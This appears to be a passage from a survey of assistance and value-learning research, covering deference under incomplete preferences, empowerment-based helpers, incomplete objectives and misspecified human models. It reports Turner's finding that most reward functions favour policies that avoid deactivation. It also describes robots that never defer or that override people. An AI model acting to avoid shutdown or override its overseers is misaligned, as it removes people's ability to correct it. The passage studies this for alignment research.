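Suppose she is choosing between two holidays. The first scores 8 for rest and 2 for adventure, and the second scores 3 for rest and 6 for adventure. If someone makes her choose, she might settle on a weight between 0 and 1 for rest, give adventure the remainder, and add up the weighted scores. The first holiday wins when the weight on rest is above 4/9. If her weight on a given day is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, she picks the first holiday about 64% of the time.

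She hasn't made a mistake on any of those days. But a robot that assumes she has a single reward function will conclude that she prefers the first holiday and chooses wrongly 36% of the time. By the result described earlier, a robot that is certain about her preferences and considers her error-prone will never defer to her.

The paper's remedy is to let her say that she can't compare the two options. The robot then learns a separate reward function for each of her aims, and counts one option as better only when it is better for every aim. If she makes no other errors, no alternative is then better than deferring for every aim. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual way of training language models, in which people must pick the better of two answers, is flawed from the start.

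Forced choices create a real problem, but it doesn't follow that deference requires incomplete preferences. The argument for that requirement is about a robot with no uncertainty. An uncertain robot with an ordinary reward function may still defer to someone it considers error-prone, as the robot in the off-switch game did over a wide range of beliefs. Allowing incomplete preferences doesn't help a robot with no uncertainty when the person also makes real mistakes, because deferring is then dominated again.

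A choice can also be undominated without being the best one. If the robot's proposal is better for one aim and the status quo is better for another, neither dominates the other, so the robot could go ahead without asking and still avoid a dominated choice. Benavoli and colleagues have the robot take no action in such cases, which is a sensible default, but avoiding dominated choices doesn't by itself require it.

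Incomplete preferences also change what it means to serve this person as well as possible. Even an informed robot couldn't name the best holiday for her, because neither is better. It could only avoid a holiday that was worse than another on both counts. Regret would also no longer be a single number.

### Learning the goal later

A robot can defer to a person only if she is there to answer. Sometimes it has to act before it finds out what she wants, as in the case Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli studied.

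Suppose a robot is looking after an empty workshop while the owner travels. When she returns, she is equally likely to want it fitted out for woodwork or pottery. The right workshop is worth 10 to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. While she is away, the robot can rent the room to a woodworker, who pays 2 a day but fits it out permanently for woodwork, or to a storage company, which pays 1 a day and leaves the room as it was, so that the robot can quickly fit it out either way.

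| Days until she returns | Average regret with the woodworker | Average regret with the storage company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 |

If she will be back within five days, the robot should keep both possibilities open. If she will be away longer, the extra rent is worth more than the flexibility. In both cases, a robot that knew her plans would do better, because it would choose the woodworker or the storage company to suit them.

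The goals a person might later announce are often hard to list. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a method that doesn't need an accurate list. It rewards the robot for its assigned task and penalises it for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. If a badly written reward function sends a factory robot to the wrong place, the designers can correct the function, but that won't help much if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. Turner found that the penalty produced cautious but effective behaviour in small grid worlds, even when he generated the other tasks at random, so they carried no information about the right goal.

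The robot here preserves its own ability to help, which can conflict with deferring to the person. Turner proves that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open by avoiding deactivation. A robot can't pursue its goal once it is off, even if that goal is to be ready for whatever the person asks for next. To avoid this conflict, a designer could have the robot protect the person's options instead of its own.

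### Keeping the person's options open

Empowerment measures how much control someone has over what happens next. Its usual definition comes from information theory:

empowerment of a state = maximum, over ways of choosing her actions, of I(her actions; the final state)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing her actions would reduce our uncertainty about the final state. If each sequence of actions leads to a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. A button that lights one of ten lamps at random gives her no empowerment, because she can't choose which lamp lights.

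*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. With all the doors shut, she can only stay where she is, so her empowerment is 0. If the robot opens B and C, she can reach three places, counting where she is, and her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Opening A and D as well would add nothing. A robot that tried to infer her goal might open B when she wanted C.

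If the robot can open both doors at once, it does as well as the informed robot without knowing her goal. But if each door takes a minute, the informed robot opens the right one first, while the empowering robot has an even chance of opening the wrong one first, so she waits half a minute longer on average. With ten useful doors, the average extra wait would be four and a half minutes. Keeping options open works best when she has few options, or when helping with one goal also helps with the others.

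In an experiment by Du and colleagues, a simulated person was trapped by blocks that only the robot could move. The robot could see the person and the blocks but not the person's goal. The next table gives the results of 100 trials in which the person started in the centre of the grid, surrounded by four blocks. The step counts leave out failed trials.

| Robot | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
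|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, with the true one missing | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal with every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

With a short and correct list of goals, inference did much better than empowerment and almost as well as the robot that knew the goal. It failed when the robot put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no further evidence, so both were stuck. A robot that maximised empowerment would have moved the block. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, which would make sense here because a robot could use inference until the person seemed stuck, then switch to empowerment.

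Du and colleagues also tested empowerment with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two automatic copilots. Both copilots received a reward for successful landings but didn't have the site's location. One also received a small bonus for states from which ten random action sequences led to widely varying positions, a quick substitute for calculating empowerment. People landed in 33% of rounds with that copilot and 17% with the other (p < 0.0001). The copilot with the bonus had learned to keep the craft slow and stable, which made steering easier.

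This shows that the bonus helped, but not that a robot can manage without any knowledge of the goal, because the reward for landing already gave both copilots a good deal of information about what the players wanted. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered without landing, because a craft can go almost anywhere while it is hovering but not once it has landed.

### Counting only the options she might use

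*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes a different measure, effective empowerment, to reduce this problem. Ordinary empowerment is the most control she could have if she chose her actions for that purpose. Effective empowerment depends on how she and the robot actually behave, so a room she could enter but never does no longer counts. It is the mutual information between her current action and later states, added up over time with later steps counting for less.

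The paper also proves a link between empowerment and reward. If the robot looks far enough ahead, the average reward the person gets is at least proportional to the square root of her effective empowerment, so quadrupling the empowerment doubles the guaranteed minimum. But the proof assumes that she is noisily rational, that she can eventually reach every state, and that her possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states. The guarantee applies to the average over all those reward functions and is much weaker for one person with one goal. The minimum may also be far below the reward she would get from a robot that knew her goal.

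In experiments with Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the robot assisted a program trained to imitate human players.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three kitchens, but the robot that inferred rewards did no better than random actions in the coordination ring and much worse than random in the cramped room. The table therefore shows that this version of reward inference worked badly, not that inferring preferences is a bad approach. No real people took part, and the comparison didn't include a robot that knew the reward, so we can't tell how much regret remained.

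The robot had learned to follow the player's lead. In one game, it waited for the player to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. This made the player's choice matter more. A robot that knew the goal was to serve soup quickly might have filled the nearly full pot first.

### When more options are not what she wants

People sometimes want fewer options. The 2024 paper gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them far less choice about where to go on holiday. Nobody would want a robot to discourage them for that reason. Someone who is giving up smoking might ask a robot to hide her cigarettes, but a robot that maximised her empowerment would leave them within reach. Measuring effective empowerment doesn't solve this, because a smoker who often gives in does use the option. The robot has to learn at least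 that she would rather not have it, which is a fact about θ.

Helping one person can take options away from another. Suppose boxes block her front door, and the robot moves them in front of her neighbour's. She can now go out as well as stay in, so she gains one bit of empowerment and the neighbour loses one. If the robot counts only her options, the move scores as pure gain. Adding up both people's empowerment gives the same total whether the robot moves the boxes or leaves them, even if the neighbour urgently needs to get out. The 2024 paper assumes a single person and warns designers to be careful about whose empowerment they maximise. Designers could also reverse the sign of the objective and train a robot to reduce a political opponent's options.

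Deference can also leave out other people's interests. If an action is worth 10 to the person and −30 to her neighbour, and she considers only herself, she will let the robot go ahead. Her regret is zero, but the neighbour is harmed and had no way to switch the robot off.

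## When the robot's assumptions about the person are wrong

Most of the guarantees described so far assume that the true θ is among the values the robot considers and that the robot knows how θ leads to what the person does. In practice, both assumptions are usually false to some degree. The robot relies on them to calculate its expected regret and decide whether a question is worth asking, so if either is false, it may calculate an expected regret of zero while doing the person serious harm.

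### Leaving out something she values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the things she cares about. The world has L attributes, and she wants more of each, but the robot maximizes an objective that covers fewer than L of them. Each attribute has a lower limit. Because resources are limited, at some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

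The first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute its objective omits has fallen to its lower limit. If one were still above its limit, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

Suppose a person has $4,000 in savings and a robot is improving her house. Having x thousand dollars in savings is worth 10 − 10/2ˣ to her, and so is having x thousand spent on the house. The first thousand in either is worth 5 and the second 2.5, but the first thousand of debt takes away 10 and the second another 20. The robot's objective includes only the house.

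| Spent on the house | Savings | Worth of the house | Worth of the savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4,000 | 0 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| $4,000 | $0 | 9.4 | 0 | 9.4 |
| $5,000 | −$1,000 | 9.7 | −10 | −0.3 |
| $7,000 | −$3,000 | 9.9 | −70 | −60.1 |

The robot helps at first, because the money does her more good spent on the house than kept in savings. An informed robot would stop at $2,000, but this one continues until it reaches her credit limit. If she can't borrow, she ends up no better off than when it started. If she can borrow $3,000, her regret is about 75.

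The second theorem gives the exact condition under which this kind of loss has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, pursuing any incomplete objective will eventually push her utility below any level we choose, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it doesn't hold, this harm isn't guaranteed for at least one incomplete objective.

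The house example meets the condition because returns diminish. The condition would fail if every thousand spent on the house were worth 2 to her and every thousand in savings were worth 1, however much she already had of either. The robot could then borrow without limit to spend on the house and she would keep gaining, which seldom happens in real trade-offs.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the first two are easier to measure. When the system optimises only those two, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. In the paper's calculations, optimising any other two attributes also leaves the designers worse off than at the start.

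### Fixing an incomplete objective

One remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain on its objective is then a real gain for the person, as long as the objective correctly values the attributes it mentions. But the robot with $4,000 to spend could do nothing, because improving the house would lower her savings. It is also hard to build a robot that can act without changing a large and unknown set of attributes.

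The person could instead revise the robot's objective as it works. This doesn't help if the robot is wasteful, since it might destroy a great deal of something she values for a tiny improvement in something its objective includes. In the worst case, her best choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers something its objective omits only to raise something it includes.

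With such a robot, she should mention the attributes that currently give her the most extra value per unit of resource. Small improvements on this objective then provably make her better off. In the example, she would mention only the house, let the robot spend $2,000, and stop it when another dollar would be worth as much in savings as in the house. Her regret would be zero, even though the robot would never learn that she cares about savings.

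With more attributes, this method may stop short of the best state. Combining the two remedies can solve this. At each stage, the person mentions only the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resource, and the robot holds the rest constant. If returns diminish in the way the proof requires, this process converges on the best possible state, even though the robot's objective never includes more than two attributes.

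The person has to know which attributes matter most to her at each stage, and the robot has to work slowly enough for her to react. The robot must also let her change its objective, which depends on the conditions for deference discussed earlier.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that omissions are a fundamental problem that better engineering cannot eliminate, comparable to the gaps in contracts between people. Human workers fill those gaps partly by considering what their community thinks is wrong. For example, a builder whose contract mentions only the house still knows not to run up debts in the owner's name. The paper argues that robots will need some way to do the same.

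### An unknown weight and a missing attribute

A robot that isn't sure whether the person cares about her savings is in a much better position than one that doesn't represent savings. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that she values them as in the table and a 90% chance that she doesn't care about them at all. To maximise expected value, it spends about $3,660 and leaves her $340. If she does care, she gets 11.3, which is 3.7 less than the best possible.

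A robot that gives a 1% chance that she cares borrows about $1,320, and she gets −5.3 if she does care. This is a bad result, but the robot does stop, because the expected harm of more borrowing eventually outweighs the shrinking benefit of further work on the house. A robot without the attribute has nothing to weigh against that benefit, so it borrows up to her credit limit.

The difference also affects what the robots learn. If she objects to the first loan, the uncertain robot becomes more confident that savings matter to her. The other robot can't draw this conclusion, because none of its hypotheses involve savings. It might decide instead that she likes home improvements less than it thought. It also sees no reason to ask about her savings, since no answer could change what it thinks best.

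### Noticing that nothing fits

A robot that tracks probabilities over several hypotheses usually assumes that one of them is right. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) try to detect when none of them is. In their example, a robot arm is carrying a cup and a person pushes it away from her body, which also brings the arm a little closer to the table. If the robot has no feature for distance from people, it concludes that she wants the cup carried lower, and carries it lower for the rest of the way.

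Their method compares her push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about. If she pushed much harder than necessary, she probably meant to change something else. The score is

k / (2 × (size of her push² − size of the smallest push²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. Suppose k is 2 and she pushes with a force of 3 towards the table and 4 sideways, a total force of 5. A push of 3 straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, so the score is 2/(2 × 16), or about 0.06. With a sideways force of only 1, the score would be 1. The robot converts the score into a probability that the push concerned something it knows about, and learns less from the push when this probability is low.

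Bobu and colleagues first collected pushes from 12 people and confirmed that scores were higher when people were correcting a feature the robot knew about (p = 0.0017). They then ran a study in which 12 participants corrected a robot as it carried a cup. When participants corrected something outside the robot's model, the new method kept the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one than a method that learned from every push, as measured by the features (p = 0.001). When the robot knew the feature, the two methods didn't differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task.

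The last result makes sense because the robot still doesn't know what it is missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the approach to demonstrations and has the same limitation. In one example, the robot considers only distance from the table, while the person is trying to keep a coffee mug upright. A standard method produces meaningless estimates that swing back and forth. With the new method, the robot quickly loses confidence in the input and changes its estimate much less, but it doesn't learn to hold the mug upright.

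Detection therefore prevents the harm caused by learning the wrong lesson, but not the harm caused by the missing attribute. It can also fail. If the person pushes the arm straight down to get it away from her face, the robot will confidently learn that she wants it lower, because her push is an efficient way to lower it.

### What she wants and how she pursues it

The second premise is that the robot knows how θ produces behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a robot could infer without that knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns her reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. The robot sees the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

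Suppose she always chooses lunch A from A, B and C. The table gives three explanations that fit her choices equally well.

| How she chooses | What she thinks of A | What the robot should bring |
|---|---|---|
| Picks what she likes most | It is the best | A |
| Picks what she likes least | It is the worst | B or C |
| Follows a habit | It is no better or worse than the others | Anything |

Every reward function fits her behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. Unlike with the ambiguity discussed earlier, watching her in more environments may not help, because if we reverse both her reward function and her planner, the new pair predicts the same behaviour everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever policy the robot chooses, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible regret.

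We would normally reject the second explanation as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't justify this by preferring simpler explanations. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function produces her whole policy, so any explanation that fits must contain that policy and can't be much simpler than it.

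We can easily write an explanation of a person's behavior that is only slightly longer than the policy she follows. For example, we can say that she wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds, which adds a few lines of code to the policy and implies that she never makes mistakes. We can also say that she wants nothing and simply follows the policy. If we have a sensible explanation, we can reverse it by adding two minus signs, one to what she wants and one to how she pursues it, so simplicity barely distinguishes her preferences from their opposite.

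A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it must specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect what people will pay, and they seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The rest assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the conclusion.

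Their most realistic example is a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his manner, that he does have them. Her call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. If a robot guessed the wrong goal, its advice on the next hand could be the worst possible.

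### Do modest assumptions suffice?

People infer one another's preferences all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observed behaviour alone can't supply these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will suffice, but they don't prove this.

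In a simple setting, a robot can do well by assuming only that a person picks the best option more often than any other. Chan and colleagues consider a person who chooses repeatedly from the same options, with each choice independent of the last. The robot sees what she picks and gives her whichever option she has picked most often so far. It doesn't need to know why she makes mistakes or how much she likes each option. If there are two options whose values differ by 1, and she picks the better one 90% of the time, her expected total loss is at most 2.5, however many times she chooses. At 60%, the limit is about 49.5.

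The assumption rules out the possibility that a person picks what she likes least. But her choices cannot confirm the assumption, and it is false for people who consistently misjudge what is good for them.

A robot that must act in new situations needs a fuller model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete model would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science, so a robot's model will always be at least slightly wrong. For example, most methods assume that people discount later rewards by the same proportion at every step, although considerable evidence suggests otherwise. Skalse and Abate also report that a 2019 attempt to learn people's biases from data ran into significant practical difficulties.

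### How much accuracy the human model needs

Even a slight error in the robot's model of a person can do serious damage, which matters if the model will always be slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for a robot that picks the θ under which its model gives the observed actions the highest probability. They prove that when actions are continuous, for any model and any set of observed actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation and still lead the robot to a θ far from the true one.

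Suppose an action is any number from 0 to 1, and people with a θ near 0 prefer low numbers while people with a θ near 1 prefer high ones. One person has a θ near 0 but greatly overvalues a tiny range of actions around 1. Because the range is small, her behaviour as a whole differs little from what the model predicts. But if the robot sees her choose 1, it wrongly infers that her θ is near 1.

The proof puts the quirk exactly where the robot happens to have data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and they find a condition under which small errors in the model cause only small errors in θ. The logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. Then

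expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

The divergence here is the KL divergence at the true θ, averaged over the situations she encounters. If c is 4 and the divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, so a typical error in θ is about 0.1 or less.

The reason is easiest to see with plenty of data. The robot picks the θ that fits best under its model, so this θ fits at least as well as the true one. It can fit better by at most the divergence, because no model can fit the person's behaviour better than her own action probabilities do. Strong concavity means that any θ that fits almost as well as the best one must be close to it, so when the divergence is small, the true θ is close to the robot's.

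The condition fails if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a small grid where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A robot that sees someone go up can't tell a low θ from a high one.

They also used simulations to test how errors in the robot's model of a person affect the reward it infers. In one, a person could walk to a distant goal or stop at a nearer one worth less, with a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction at each step. Some simulated people underestimated this chance and headed for the distant goal even when the route was dangerous. Others cared too little about later rewards and stopped at the nearer one. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the robot's model of the person.

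To include real mistakes, the researchers recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot had to infer where the landing pad was from how the program played. Its estimate improved as its model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people actually played.

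These results are encouraging, but the robot had only one unknown number to infer in each experiment. Hong and colleagues also measured error in θ rather than regret, because a robot may later use what it has learned in a different environment, and in some environments a small error in the reward function causes a large loss.

### When she doesn't yet know what she wants

A person who is still finding out what she likes breaks the second premise, because her early choices reflect guesses and the robot's actions affect what she learns. Chan and colleagues model this situation as an assistive multi-armed bandit. The person has several options with fixed but unknown average values. In each round she suggests one, the robot picks that one or another, and only she sees how good the robot's pick was.

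Suppose a person can have a familiar lunch that is always worth 0.5 to her, or a new one that is worth 1 on 70% of days and 0 on the rest. She tries the new one first and then always asks for whichever has the higher average so far. The first try has a 30% chance of disappointing her, and if it does, she goes back to the familiar lunch. A robot that assumes she already knows her tastes will take her repeated requests as strong evidence that she prefers the familiar lunch, and will bring it every day. Neither of them then learns that the new lunch is better on average, and she loses an average of 0.2 a day by not having it.

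A robot that knew she was learning would bring the new lunch a few more times. Chan and colleagues prove that this approach can work in general, provided she suggests the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot keeps trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise follows her most frequent suggestion. The share of rounds in which it chooses a worse option then shrinks towards zero.

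They also simulated people with different learning strategies choosing among four options for 50 rounds. Each round gave a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows how much a robot's help changed the total reward.

| How she learns | Robot knows her strategy | Robot assumes she usually picks the best so far | Robot assumes she already knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far | 2.13 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
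| Repeats an option after a 1, switches after a 0 | 3.75 | 0.94 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that are good or little tried | 2.43 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

A robot that ignored her learning was worse than no help for every strategy except the fourth. One likely reason is that it overrode experiments she would otherwise have made. When the robot knew her strategy, the small loss in the last row came from its approximate training. In principle, it could have matched her performance by following every suggestion.

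In the middle column, the robot's model was wrong in four of the five rows, but the robot still helped every learner who had much room to improve. Other wrong models did worse. For example, a robot that expected the person to switch after every 0 reduced her reward by 0.60 when she usually picked the option that had done best so far.

The robot's help produced the largest gain when the person repeated an option after a reward of 1 and switched after a reward of 0. This strategy isn't very good on its own because she keeps returning to bad options, but the robot can tell from her next suggestion exactly how the last round went, so it can learn as well as if it saw the rewards itself. Across 12 strategies, regret with the robot's help tended to be lower when the person's first five suggestions revealed more about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

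Chan and colleagues also tried a version in which the robot could either pick an option itself or let the person pick. The trained robot first gave her a range of options, then watched what she chose, and finally picked what seemed to be her favourite. A robot trained to help someone who already knew her tastes skipped the first stage.

These simulations involved no real people, and the value of each option stayed the same. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed algorithms for changing preferences, but these assume that the person always knows what she currently wants. Neither model covers someone whose tastes change while she is still discovering them. In that case, the robot may learn what she liked only after her tastes have changed.
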